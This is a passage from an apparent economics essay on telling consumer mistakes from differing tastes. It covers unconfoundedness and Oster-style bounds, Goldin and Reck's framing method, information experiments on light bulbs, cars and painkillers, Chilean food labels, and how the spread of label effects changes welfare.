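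Experts choosing for themselves have no motive to mislead, but they can still make mistakes they sincerely believe in. Obstetricians and estate agents seem to know better than some of the advice they give, so comparing that advice with their own choices exposes the difference. The same comparison doesn't expose the Canadian financial advisers' mistakes, because they believed their own advice.

Agreement among experts does not prove that they are right, since the advisers agreed about passive funds roughly as completely as pharmacists agree about aspirin. But anyone can check the pharmacists' choice by reading the labels. Larger decisions have to be checked against results, such as the health of mothers and babies, the price of a house or the return on a portfolio. The physicians giving birth and the estate agents pass this test and the advisers fail it, but nobody has the evidence to apply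 it to the Swedish guidelines.

Some professionals can discover their mistakes more easily than others. An obstetrician sees within hours how a delivery went, and an estate agent learns the sale price within weeks or months. A financial adviser may need decades to distinguish a bad fund from bad luck, and if her colleagues hold the same funds, comparing returns with them will not help. Shared errors are most likely to last in fields like this, where people learn mainly from each other.

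If a profession makes the same mistake as its clients, a researcher can measure results directly, for example by comparing what people earn from investment funds after fees with what a low-fee index fund of similar risk would have earned. This is harder for goods that people value for more than one reason. A mother, for instance, may care about pain and recovery time as well as her risk of infection. Experts' choices are still useful for such goods if they differ most from other people's where expert knowledge is most relevant, and if experts pay the same prices and receive the same service as everyone else.

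## Telling different tastes from mistaken beliefs

The soda study and the expert comparisons both assume that mistakes explain why people who know more buy differently from otherwise similar people who know less. But people who know more about a product may also like it more or less than others do, so part of the difference may be taste.

Unconfoundedness, the assumption behind the soda estimates, rules this out. Allcott and colleagues write it as

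b ⊥ ln s* | a, x, c,

where b is a household's bias, as measured by its knowledge and self-control scores, and s* is the amount it would buy without bias. The letters after the bar stand for its measured tastes, its other characteristics and its county. The formula means that, among households that match on everything after the bar, bias is statistically independent of unbiased purchases. Suppose two such households score 60 and 80 percent on the nutrition test. Their scores should give no clue about which would buy more soda if both were fully informed. The households can still have different tastes, as long as the differences are unrelated to their scores.

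### How an unmeasured taste distorts the estimate

Suppose one unit of knowledge lowers log purchases by 0.5. Suppose also that knowledgeable people like the product less, for reasons unrelated to what they know, and that this lowers their log purchases by another 0.3 per unit of knowledge. A researcher who can't measure taste will attribute both differences to knowledge and estimate its effect as −0.8.

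For a household whose knowledge is 0.4 units below the expert benchmark, the researcher predicts that information would lower log purchases by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and concludes that the household buys 27 percent too much, as a share of what it buys now. The true effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it overconsumes by only 18 percent. The researcher has counted part of the household's taste for the product as a mistake, which makes the estimate of γ 60 percent too high, whatever the price elasticity. If everyone were like this household and the product harmed nobody else, a tax based on that estimate would still achieve 64 percent of the possible gain, by the formula in the second section.

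The error can also go in the opposite direction, because people who know a lot about wine probably like it more than most. If this difference in taste raises log purchases by 0.3 per unit of knowledge, the researcher estimates an effect of −0.2 and puts the household's overconsumption at 8 percent instead of 18. If it raises them by 0.6, the estimate is +0.1, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the household should buy 4 percent more.

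Only the part of taste that the controls miss biases the estimate. In the first example, a survey question that captured two thirds of the difference in taste would change the estimate to −0.6 and reduce the predicted overconsumption to 21 percent. A researcher who can't measure the rest may still be able to justify bounds on its effect. If the estimate is −0.8 and unmeasured taste changes log purchases by between −0.3 and +0.1 per unit of knowledge, the true effect is between −0.5 and −0.9, and the household overconsumes by 18 to 30 percent.

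### Comparing identical products

Bronnenberg and colleagues compared only matched products to reduce the influence of differences in taste. Without matching, people who bought the national brand because only it came in cherry flavour could look misinformed. They dropped fresh produce, deli products and a few other categories because the records don't describe these products well enough to match them.

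Matching can't account for attributes that the records leave out, such as the comfort of a familiar name. The researchers checked whether well-informed people have unusual tastes in the recorded attributes, and found no relationship between people's knowledge and their preference for, say, tablets over caplets. Experts may well have ordinary tastes in unrecorded attributes too. But knowing whether someone likes tablets tells us little about whether she likes a familiar name, which matters more here.

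Bronnenberg and colleagues also expect any remaining differences in taste to make their estimates too low. If anything, physicians care more than other people about the quality of medicine, and chefs about the quality of food. If national brands are better, experts have an extra reason to buy them, so comparing experts with other shoppers understates those shoppers' mistakes. Income has a similar effect. The store-brand share of people's headache remedies rises steadily with education only after the researchers control for income.

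This argument is convincing for quality but less so for comfort. Handling hundreds of boxes a day may stop a pharmacist from feeling anything about brand names, and might do so even if she knew no more about the ingredients than anyone else. Using her as the benchmark would then make an ordinary shopper's fondness for Bayer look like a mistake.

### Do close substitutes make the assumption safer?

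Allcott and colleagues dispute in a footnote that the painkiller study is more believable than the soda study. Many readers will think it is, because tastes for soda vary widely while one aspirin is much like another. But if the store brand and the national brand were perfect substitutes, they argue, everyone who paid extra would be making a mistake, and a researcher could calculate the cost by adding up the price premiums, without looking at what pharmacists buy. Experts are useful only if the products might differ in some way that people care about, and then the researcher has to assume that experts care about that difference as much as other people do. The soda study makes the same assumption, and so, they note, do the studies of health insurance, caesareans and estate agents.

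Matching products doesn't remove the assumption, as the footnote says, but the assumption may be riskier in some studies than in others. Tastes for soda vary a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating in the survey is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.36. Even a weak link between knowledge and taste for soda could therefore distort the estimate badly. Between two aspirins of the same strength, the remaining differences in taste concern things like packaging and familiarity. These tastes probably vary less, so the same weak link would probably distort the estimate less.

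### Measuring tastes and watching the estimates move

Drinks differ from one another more than aspirins do, so people's choices among them may reflect tastes as well as mistaken beliefs. Allcott and colleagues therefore asked people about their tastes. Other things equal, someone who rates her enjoyment of soda at 10 out of 10 buys about 75 percent more sugary drinks than someone who rates it at 0. Someone who gives health the highest importance buys about 23 percent less than someone who gives it the lowest.

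The self-control score may pick up tastes that these ratings miss, and this risk appears serious. When the researchers drop self-control from the comparison, the coefficient on taste for soda rises from 0.560 to 0.894. This implies that people who like soda most score about 0.4 lower for self-control than otherwise similar people who like it least, which is more than the gap between answering "not at all" and "somewhat".

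To judge how much unmeasured tastes matter, researchers can leave out some of the measured variables and see how far the estimates move. The table shows the results for soda. R² is the share of the variation in log purchases that the included variables explain.

| Variables left out | Effect of knowledge | Effect of self-control | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.854 | −0.825 | 0.285 |
| Tastes, health concern, income and education | −1.187 | −1.163 | 0.250 |
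| Other demographics, such as age and household size | −0.939 | −0.775 | 0.272 |
| County | −0.851 | −0.865 | 0.166 |

Leaving out tastes, health concern, income and education makes both effects about 40 percent larger. For a household with average scores, predicted overconsumption would rise from 31 to 41 percent. Leaving out the other demographics or the county makes much less difference. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that unmeasured differences may not matter much either, but they warn that the test is inconclusive because the R² is low. Even with every variable included, the regression leaves more than 70 percent of the variation in purchases unexplained. Some of that variation must be chance, such as a bulk purchase just before the year ended, and some could be taste.

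Emily Oster's work on this problem, which Allcott and colleagues cite, compares the movement in an estimate with the rise in R². A simple version assumes that unmeasured tastes would move the estimate as much, for each point of R², as the measured variables did. The corrected effect is then

β₁ − (β₀ − β₁) × (Rmax − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀),

where β₀ and R₀ are the effect and the R² before adding the variables, and β₁ and R₁ are the same figures afterwards. Rmax is the R² the researcher would get by measuring every relevant taste. Nobody knows Rmax, so the researcher has to try different values.

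For soda, controlling for tastes, health concern, income and education raises R² by only 0.035 but reduces the effect of knowledge by 0.333. If also controlling for unmeasured tastes would raise R² by another 0.035, to 0.32, the corrected effects are −0.521 for knowledge and −0.487 for self-control, and average overconsumption is about 20 percent instead of 31 percent. If it would raise R² to about 0.37, both effects almost disappear.

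This calculation is rough, since it corrects each effect separately, and it may be too pessimistic. The researchers chose their questions to capture the tastes most likely to matter, so the tastes they missed may have less to do with bias. The answer also depends on which measured variables the unmeasured tastes are assumed to resemble. Adding the county raises R² by 0.119 and hardly changes either effect, so if unmeasured tastes behaved like differences between counties, the original estimates would be about right. But unmeasured tastes are more likely to behave like measured tastes, so the small changes in the last two rows of the table are less reassuring than they look.

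### When taste comes before knowledge

Tastes often affect what people know, because people learn about what they care about. Someone who worries about her health may read about nutrition and avoid soda, but she would have avoided it even if she had read nothing. Comparing her with a less worried neighbour therefore overstates how far knowledge reduces soda drinking. Comparing members of a wine lovers' club with non-members would understate how far knowledge reduces wine drinking, because the members learn about wine in order to enjoy more of it.

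The painkiller study dealt with this problem by looking at people's occupations as well as their knowledge of ingredients. But a choice of career can still reflect broader tastes, as it presumably does for chefs. This matters more when researchers use experts' own purchases as the benchmark than in the soda study, which uses only dietitians' test scores. Even if people became dietitians because they disliked soda, their dislike wouldn't enter the estimate. The danger in the soda study is that ordinary shoppers who dislike soda, or worry about their health, learn more about nutrition than other shoppers do.

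People also learn from using a product. Households that buy more headache remedies choose store brands more often, perhaps because they have learned that the cheap pills work. But heavy buyers also have more to save by switching, so their experience doesn't measure knowledge alone. Bronnenberg and colleagues leave experience out of their main comparison and report that adding it doesn't change their core findings.

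Knowledge may change tastes. Suppose a man learns how much sugar is in cola, cuts down, and after a year finds it too sweet. If he then rates his enjoyment of cola at 2 out of 10, a researcher who controls for that rating will attribute his low purchases to taste and miss part of the information's effect. But without the rating, the researcher may attribute to knowledge the low purchases of informed people who never liked cola. A single survey can't distinguish those people from the man whose tastes changed. Experiments that inform people at random avoid this problem because who learns the facts doesn't depend on their existing tastes.

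### People whose choices don't depend on the frame

All these comparisons need outside evidence of who is well informed. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, look instead for people who would make the same choice however the options were presented. They call a feature of the presentation a frame if it can affect what people choose but not what they want. An example is the default, the option people get if they do nothing.

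Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper illustrates the method with a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 percent allow it when they have to opt out. Each customer sees only one policy, so the company can't directly observe who would have chosen differently under the other.

Goldin and Reck avoid this problem by assuming that making an option the default never drives anyone away from it. The 40 percent who opt in would then also share their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35 percent who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. Together they make up the 75 percent of customers whose choices are consistent, and 40/75, or 53 percent, of them share their data.

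Goldin and Reck need three more assumptions to treat those choices as preferences: the default does not change what people want, the customers under the two policies are alike, and people who would choose the same option under both policies are choosing what they prefer.

The method gives no information about whether the other 25 percent of customers, who accept whatever the default is, want to share data. The proportion of all customers who want to share could therefore be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of this group does, to 65 percent, if all of them do. Economists call it partial identification when a researcher can establish only a range like this. If some customers defy the default, sharing only when the company makes it harder, the range widens to between 5 and 100 percent, which is almost useless.

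To get a single figure, the researcher has to assume something about everyone else. The relationship is

P = P_C − Cov(Y, C)/E(C),

where P is the share of all customers who want to share data and P_C is the share among consistent customers. E(C) is the proportion of customers who are consistent. The covariance is positive if people who want to share data are more likely than others to be consistent. If wanting to share has nothing to do with consistency, the covariance is zero and P equals P_C. A weaker assumption is that the two are unrelated among people with the same measured characteristics. As Goldin and Reck point out, this is similar to what the expert studies assume.

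Extrapolating from the consistent group can give the wrong answer even when that group is large. Suppose the company makes its form easier to use, and 45 percent of customers now allow it to use their data under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out. Now 95 percent of customers are consistent. The easier form has made another 20 percent of customers consistent, but only a quarter of them want to share their data, because the percentage who consistently choose to share has risen by only 5 points. Between 45 and 50 percent of all customers therefore want to share. A researcher who applied the original 53 percent to everybody would have reported a majority in favour. This test requires that the easier form doesn't change what anyone wants or make anyone less consistent.

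### What pension savers prefer

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49.1 percent before the change to 85.9 percent after it. These figures imply that 63.2 percent were consistent, of whom 77.7 percent preferred to join. The table shows what follows for the others under different assumptions.

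| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They like joining no more than consistent employees do | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
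| They follow the default when too little is at stake to justify the effort of choosing | 56% | 69% |

The third row is hard to believe, because groups with more consistent employees also had a stronger preference for joining. With other measured characteristics held equal, employees paid over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those paid under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the better-paid group was 41 points more likely to prefer joining. If the same pattern holds within groups, the second row applies. The last two rows each give a single figure, and we can't tell from the data which row's assumption is right, but both imply that most employees who follow the default would rather join.

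All these figures depend on the assumption that consistent employees choose what is best for them. The assumption fails if a mistake affects people in the same way under both frames. An employee who gives too little weight to her retirement may refuse to join under either policy, and the method would count this as her preference. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent ones chose not to join, which might be a mistake of this kind.

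Employees who didn't join the pension plan may have had a good reason. The firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to a limit, but employees could keep this money only if they stayed for two years. Goldin and Reck find that the groups least likely to stay that long were also the least keen to join, and this accounts for over 90 percent of the variation between groups. That is consistent with a sensible decision by people who expected to leave, but it doesn't rule out a mistake, because impatient people may be quicker both to leave a job and to neglect their pensions.

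The same limitation makes the method unsuitable for most of the mistakes in the painkiller study, because a shopper who believes Bayer is stronger than the store brand will probably buy Bayer whichever one is at eye level.

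## Experiments that inform consumers and watch their choices

Researchers can test whether shoppers buy Bayer by mistake with an information experiment. They tell the facts to some shoppers, chosen at random, and compare what those shoppers would pay with what the rest would pay. Because the choice is random, researchers don't need the unconfoundedness assumption, and the difference between the two groups seems to show the average bias.

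This conclusion depends on a different assumption, that the information is a pure nudge: an intervention that removes a bias completely and affects choice in no other way. Let b be the average bias, r the share of it that the information removes, and m any other effect of the information on what people would pay. The researchers observe only the total change,

τ = rb + m.

For a pure nudge, r is 1 and m is 0, so τ equals b. Otherwise, a change of $2 could mean that people had a bias of $4 and the information removed half of it, or that they had no bias and the whole change came from the researchers persuading them.

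### Light bulbs online

Allcott and Taubinsky used this approach to study compact fluorescent light bulbs (CFLs), which use a quarter as much electricity as incandescent bulbs and last about eight times as long. A CFL saved an American household about $5 a year, yet in 2010 CFLs were in only 28 percent of the sockets that could take them. Households may not have known or thought about the savings. But CFLs contain mercury and take time to warm up, so some people may have had good reasons to avoid them.

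The online experiment had 1,533 participants from a panel recruited to represent the American population. Each received $10 to spend on either one CFL or a pack of four incandescents, each of which sold for about $4 in shops. They chose between the two at 15 pairs of prices, ranging from a free CFL and a $10 pack of incandescents to the reverse. If someone chose the CFL when both cost the same but switched when the incandescents were $1 cheaper, the researchers inferred that she would pay about 50 cents extra for the CFL. Participants then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of each participant's 30 choices at random, carried it out and shipped the bulbs.

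The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including electricity, and had to work out the $40 difference in a short quiz. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. A few people in the treatment group skipped the first round of choices. At the end, they valued CFLs about as much as the rest of the group did, so a wish to be consistent with earlier answers doesn't seem to have affected the results.

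The information raised what people would pay for the CFL by $2.30 on average, which is small compared with a saving of $40 but large compared with a price of $4. When both packages cost the same, about 77 percent of informed people chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

The researchers also used the two rounds of choices to find the average bias at each point on the demand curve. Among people who had preferred incandescents by up to $1, the average bias was $2.11. The equivalent price metric for the same part of the curve was 94 cents, and a government that relied on it would choose a subsidy of $1 instead of $3.

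### A subsidy or a ban

Everyone in the experiment chose one of the two packages, so undervaluing the CFL by $2 is the same mistake as overvaluing the incandescents by $2. The table applies the step-by-step method from the second section to a rising CFL subsidy, assuming the information was a pure nudge. The gain at each step is the share of purchases that switch, multiplied by the difference between the average bias and the perceived loss.

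| Change in policy | Purchases that switch | Loss buyers perceive | Average bias | Gain per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy from $0 to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | 20¢ |
| From $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | 3¢ |
| From $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | 3¢ |
| From $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −5¢ |
| From $4 to $10 | 1.7% | $5 to $9 | $1.77 | −8¢ |
| From $10 to a ban on incandescents | 4.3% | $15 | $1.77 | −57¢ |

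The best subsidy is $3, which raises welfare by 26 cents per package sold, while a ban lowers it by 44 cents. At the time, electricity companies typically offered $1 to $2 per bulb.

Nearly all the harm from a ban falls on the 4.3 percent of buyers in the last row. They chose incandescents even when these cost $10 more, so their choices don't show the most they would have paid. Allcott and Taubinsky assumed $15, based on what people said when asked. Even if these buyers would have paid only $10 extra, and their bias was still $1.77, a ban would still reduce welfare by about 22 cents per package.

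The result is more sensitive to the estimate of bias. A ban would break even if the true bias were 1.69 times the estimate, as it would be if the information had removed only 59 percent of people's mistakes. The researchers found that an unusually large group of informed people valued the two packages within a few dollars of each other, which suggests that some mistakes remained. If these people had fully counted the $40 saving, they would have had to dislike CFLs by almost exactly $40, which would be a strange coincidence.

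These people may have expected to break the bulbs or throw them away early, in which case they were right to value the saving less. Or they may have given too little weight to a long series of small savings on their electricity bills, even after seeing the total. In a rough calculation, the researchers assumed that this group should have valued the CFL as much as other informed people did. Under that assumption, the best subsidy rises to $8 and a ban produces a gain of $1.22 per package. So the experiment is evidence against a ban if the only problem is that people don't know or think about energy costs. Other mistakes could still justify a ban, as could harm from pollution, which the calculation leaves out.

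### The same lesson in a shop

Allcott and Taubinsky also tested energy-cost information in four large home improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington, DC. Between July and November 2011, research assistants offered customers in the lighting aisle a discount for answering a few questions on an iPad. A random half then saw what CFLs and incandescents would cost them to run, based on how many bulbs they needed and how long they kept their lights on. In a separate draw, the researchers randomly chose which customers received a larger discount on CFLs, worth about 63 cents a bulb.

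The larger discount raised the share of buyers who chose CFLs by about 10 points. The information raised it by only 0.4 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 5.8. The equivalent price metric was 2 cents, meaning that the information had the same estimated effect as a 2-cent price cut. Many customers responded to the discount, so they had not all made up their minds before they arrived.

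The researchers suggest several reasons why the result differed so much from the online one. The stores already displayed information about electricity use, so the control group may have known as much as the treatment group. If so, customers there had little bias left to correct. People who bought bulbs in grocery stores or drugstores, which usually displayed less information, could still have been making mistakes. Customers may also have found it hard to apply the lesson while looking through hundreds of packages, and they didn't have to pass a quiz. Finally, incandescents burn out sooner, so people who prefer them visit the lighting aisle more often and were more likely to be in the store sample, and the online experiment found that the information had a smaller effect on such people.

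The store experiment can't show how large the bias was because it measured only market shares. With demand like that in the stores, the average marginal bias could be as high as $2 even if information left the CFL's market share unchanged. Allcott and Taubinsky nevertheless think the small effect suggests a smaller bias, which would strengthen the case against a ban.

### Car buyers and fuel costs

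Fuel costs much more than the electricity for a light bulb, so car buyers have more to lose by ignoring it. The US government predicted that its fuel economy standards for 2011 to 2025 would save consumers $540 billion, mostly on petrol, and reduce harm to others by $61 billion, at a cost of $125 billion. If the savings were that large, it is hard to see why people weren't already choosing more efficient cars. One official explanation was that buyers lacked information or paid too little attention to fuel costs. *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2019) tested this explanation in two experiments and found no effect of information on the average fuel economy of the cars people bought.

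In one experiment, research assistants at seven Ford dealerships asked customers which cars they were considering and how far they drove. A random half then saw on a tablet what each car would cost them in fuel per year and over the time they planned to own it. To make the numbers vivid, the tablet also compared the savings to other purchases, such as tickets to Hawaii. The other experiment gave similar information online to people who planned to buy a car, with a compulsory quiz. The researchers later asked people what they had bought and received usable answers from 375 dealership customers and 1,489 online participants. An alliance between Ford and MIT funded the work, but Allcott and Knittel report that Ford had no control over the data or conclusions.

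The 90 percent confidence intervals rule out average fuel economy improvements of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one. After weighting the samples to resemble American buyers of new cars, the limits are 3.14 and 0.62. The standards aimed to raise fuel economy by 16.2 miles per gallon between 2005 and 2025. In the researchers' model, the best standard for correcting a mistake raises fuel economy by as much as a pure nudge would. So if the information provided was a pure nudge, ignorance and inattention could justify only a small part of the planned increase.

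### Why no effect doesn't mean no mistake

Forgetting may partly explain why the lesson had no detectable effect on car buyers. Straight after the online lesson, people rated fuel economy as slightly less important than the control group did, and would pay $92 less for an extra five miles per gallon. These differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again 4 to 18 months later. In the dealership experiment, only 48 percent of the treatment group remembered receiving the information, and 16 percent of the control group wrongly thought they had. But forgetting can't easily explain the whole result, because the lesson also had no detectable effect on people who bought a car soon afterwards.

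Many people may also have needed facts about other cars. Only 49 percent of dealership customers and 35 percent of online participants bought one of the two models they had named as their favourites. Others may not have trusted the facts, or may have found them too much effort to use when comparing cars.

Even if everyone had remembered and used the information, average fuel economy might not have changed, because buyers' mistakes could have offset one another. Suppose an efficient car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $300 more per year to own, before petrol, than one that gets 20, and petrol costs $3 a gallon. A man who drives 20,000 miles a year would save $600 on petrol with the efficient car, but buys the other one because he underestimates the saving. A woman who drives 3,000 miles a year would save only $90, but buys the efficient car because she overestimates it. If they both learn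 the facts and switch, he gains $300 a year and she gains $210, but the average fuel economy of the cars they buy stays the same.

This possibility is realistic because people in both experiments knew little about fuel costs. Only 47 percent of dealership customers and 33 percent of online participants correctly identified which of their two favourite cars was more efficient, although some of the others may have answered carelessly. Participants' estimates varied widely, with no clear tendency to be too high or too low. If people make mistakes in both directions, a fuel economy standard is a poor remedy because it pushes everyone towards efficient cars, including people who would be better off with a less efficient one.

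### Labels on store-brand painkillers

If pharmacists buy store-brand painkillers because they know the drugs are the same as the branded ones, telling other shoppers this should lead more of them to do so too. Carrera and Villas-Boas (2023) tested this in six Californian supermarkets in 2012 (*Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*). For four weeks, they put labels under the price tags of the store's own versions of painkillers and other common medicines. They compared the change in sales with the change in six similar stores.

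One store had labels explaining that the store-brand product contained the same active ingredient as the national brand, with details of its approval by the Food and Drug Administration where available. The labels raised the store brand's share of purchases by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 4, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. If the effect was small, some shoppers may already have known about the ingredients, not read the label, or doubted that the active ingredient was all that mattered. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

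Labels in two other stores showed the price difference, one store describing it as a saving from choosing the store brand and the other as an extra cost of choosing the national brand. The store brand's share rose in the first store but not in the second. If shoppers had only overlooked the price difference, we might expect either wording to correct the mistake. The contrast suggests that the wording itself matters, but it could also reflect differences between the stores.

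The most effective labels showed what other customers bought, for example the percentage who chose the store brand over the national brand. They raised the store brand's share by 6 percentage points, or 11 percent, which was more than two thirds of the effect of a price promotion. The effect was especially strong among people who usually bought the national brand. Carrera and Villas-Boas think shoppers were unsure about the quality of store brands and learned from other people's choices. Shoppers have little reason to copy each other for status, since people usually take medicine in private.

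Even so, treating this effect as a measure of bias would be risky, because the other customers may not know any more about medicine than the person reading the label. If most of them had been overpaying for the national brand by mistake, a label reporting their choices could just as easily have spread the mistake.

### When products change as well as beliefs

Since 2016, Chile has required warning labels on foods with more than a set concentration of sugar or calories. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the effect on breakfast cereals. Shoppers switched from labelled to unlabelled products, mainly by giving up products they had wrongly believed to be healthy. This suggests that the labels corrected beliefs. If the labels had simply scared people, sales should also have fallen sharply for products everyone already knew were unhealthy.

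Manufacturers changed their recipes too, and many products ended up just below the limits. An experiment in a few shops would miss this response, because a manufacturer has little reason to change a national product for a few hundred shoppers. Researchers also can't treat the whole change in what Chileans ate as a correction of mistakes, since someone who bought the same cereal as before might now be eating less sugar. Barahona and colleagues therefore built a model of how shoppers choose and how firms set prices and recipes. They estimate that the labels raised consumer welfare by 1.8 percent of spending, and that the firms' responses increased the gain.

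*Food Labeling Policies*, a later study of many kinds of food by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, found that people consumed 9 percent less sugar and 6 percent fewer calories. They mostly switched to similar products instead of giving up a type of food, and they responded more where the labels gave them new information. This fits the explanation that the labels corrected beliefs. But the whole country received the labels, so the study had no random control group like those in the American experiments.

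### How information can miss a bias or add a new one

People who pass a quiz on a lesson have read it, but they may not understand it well. At the end of the online light bulb experiment, only about 30 percent of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure for how much electricity a CFL saves. The information raised these participants' valuations by 34 percent more than those of the whole treatment group. If the bias were 34 percent larger at every point on the demand curve, the best subsidy would still be $3, but the loss from a ban would fall from 44 cents to 22 cents per package.

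People may also choose the CFL because they think the researchers want them to, which would make the bias look too large. To test for this, Allcott and Taubinsky told part of the treatment group about the CFL's mercury and slow warm-up as well as its savings. These people should have been less likely to think the researchers were promoting CFLs, yet the information still raised what they would pay by $2.14. That is 35 cents less than the increase in the rest of the treatment group, a difference that could be due to chance. Pressure to please is even less likely to affect a car purchase months later, when much more money is at stake.

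Information may also create moral pressure. Suppose a woman already knows what her bulbs cost to run, and she reads on a label how much carbon dioxide they produce. She may switch to a CFL out of guilt, though she had made no mistake about her own costs. If she buys incandescents anyway, the label may make her feel worse without changing her choice. The light bulb researchers tried to avoid this by leaving the environment out of their lesson about costs. In the car study, some online participants also learned about climate damage, and they bought slightly less efficient cars than the control group. This may be due to chance, because Allcott and Knittel tested four versions of the lesson and found no significant difference between them overall.

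Information can also cause new mistakes. The light bulb lesson added up eight years of savings without discounting them. At an interest rate of 5 percent, savings of $5 a year for eight years are worth about $32 today, not $40, and less to someone who expects to move house and leave the bulbs behind. A participant who valued the savings at $40 may have gone from undervaluing the CFL to overvaluing it. Chile's labels carry a similar risk because they divide foods into only two groups. Two cereals with almost the same amount of sugar can look very different if the limit falls between them.

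### Comparing a complex choice with a transparent one

To tell whether a lesson helped people or just pushed them in one direction, researchers need to know what each person should have chosen. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi (2022) propose a way to work this out without assuming that the lesson is a pure nudge. They ask people to value the same thing twice, once in a form that is hard to understand and once in a simple form. The gap between a person's two valuations measures how badly that person misunderstands the complex version.

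Ten dollars invested for 72 days at 1 percent a day, compounded daily, grows to about $20. Suppose a woman would pay $13 today for this investment, but $17 for a plain promise of $20 in 72 days. She undervalues the investment by $4. She will make the wrong choice only if its price is between $13 and $17, and the most she can lose is $4. If every price between zero and $20 is equally likely, her expected loss is 4²/(2 × 20), or 40 cents. An error twice as large would cost her four times as much on average.

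She may have other biases, such as being too impatient. But impatience would lower what she would pay for both versions, so the gap between the two amounts would still mainly reflect her misunderstanding of compound interest.

This test can reveal problems that average responses hide. Suppose half the people in a class undervalue the investment by $4 and the other half value it correctly. A teacher then persuades everyone to value it $4 more. The first half now value it correctly, but the second half overvalue it by $4, so the average size of the errors is unchanged. Because the average valuation rose by $4, a researcher who treated the lesson as a pure nudge would wrongly conclude that it had removed an average bias of $4.

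Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi found a similar problem in an experiment on financial education. Two lessons did equally well on test scores and on whether people's choices moved in the expected direction, but only one reduced the average size of people's errors.

The test works well for investments because a researcher can state exactly what an investment will pay. It is harder to apply to other products. Nobody can offer a transparent version of a can of cola, because nobody knows exactly how it will affect a given person's health. And if a shopper values Bayer partly because the name comforts her, describing the same pill without the name would take away part of what she wants to buy.

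## Why a label can improve average choices and lower welfare

The teacher in the last section's example corrected half the class and misled the other half, so the average error stayed the same size. A product label can have the same effect on shoppers, or a worse one. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a label does more harm than good and tests seven labels for cars and sugary drinks. All seven seem to have moved choices in the intended direction on average, but some may still have lowered welfare.

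### Why the spread of mistakes matters

As with the investments in the last section, a mistake twice as large causes four times the loss. Suppose two shoppers each overvalue a drink by $1, and each buys one fewer can when the price rises by $1. Each loses 50 cents, or $1 in total. A label then lowers the first shopper's valuation by $2 and raises the second's by $1, perhaps because he expected the drink to contain more sugar. The first now undervalues the drink by $1 and the second overvalues it by $2. On average they overvalue it by 50 cents instead of $1, and together they buy one fewer can. But the first shopper still loses 50 cents and the second now loses $2, so the total loss rises to $2.50, even though a researcher who looked only at total sales would conclude that the label had worked.

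The average of the squared errors equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. In the example, the label reduces the square of the average error from 1 to 0.25 but raises the variance from 0 to 2.25.

To apply this to a market, let δ be a person's distortion, meaning her bias γ plus any harm e to other people. Let τ be the label's effect on what she would pay, which is negative if the label puts her off. With no tax, the label changes welfare by approximately

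−½B{ρ[(δ̄ + τ̄)² − δ̄²] + 2Cov(δ, τ) + Var(τ)},

where B is the slope of total demand, δ̄ and τ̄ are averages among people close to switching, and ρ is pass-through, the share of a tax on producers that reaches the price consumers pay. The part in square brackets is the change in the squared average distortion. The last two terms are the change in variance. In the example, B is 2, ρ is 1 and the covariance is zero because both shoppers started with the same bias, so the change in welfare is −(0.25 − 1 + 2.25), or a loss of $1.50.

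If there is already a tax, or if producers charge more than the product costs to make, δ̄ in the formula falls by the amount of the tax or markup, because both discourage buying. This can make a truthful label harmful. When a firm charges $1 above cost and its customers overvalue the product by $1, they buy the right amount, so a label that corrects them would make them buy too little.

### When the average effect stops mattering

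Suppose everyone overvalues a product by $2, and a $2 tax corrects all their choices. The government then adds a label that fully corrects the half of shoppers who read it and doesn't affect the rest. If the tax stays at $2, the readers buy too little. If the government cuts it to $1, the readers still buy too little and the others buy too much. No single tax corrects both groups' choices, so the label lowers welfare even though it misleads no one. Without the tax, the same label would have removed half of the welfare loss from overvaluation.

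A government that always sets the best tax can get the right total quantity with or without a label. If a label lowers what everyone would pay by 50 cents, the government can cut the tax by 50 cents and people will buy exactly what they bought before. Only the change in variance affects welfare, and the formula becomes

−½B[2Cov(δ, τ) + Var(τ)].

This shorter formula also applies when supply is fixed, which makes pass-through zero. If a label reduces demand, the price falls until buyers purchase the same total amount as before, so the label can change only who gets the product. Suppose one bottle of wine is for sale, worth $8 to Ann and $7 to Ben, and both overvalue it by $2. Without a label, Ann bids up to $10 and Ben up to $9, so Ann gets the bottle, as she should. If a label corrects only Ann's mistake, she bids up to $8 and Ben still bids up to $9, so he gets the bottle even though it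 is worth less to him.

Most markets are somewhere in between. Allcott and colleagues assume a pass-through of 0.8 for both cars and drinks, based on earlier studies of car subsidies and soda taxes. At that rate, a fall in price cancels a fifth of a label's average effect on sales.

### Measuring each person's bias and response

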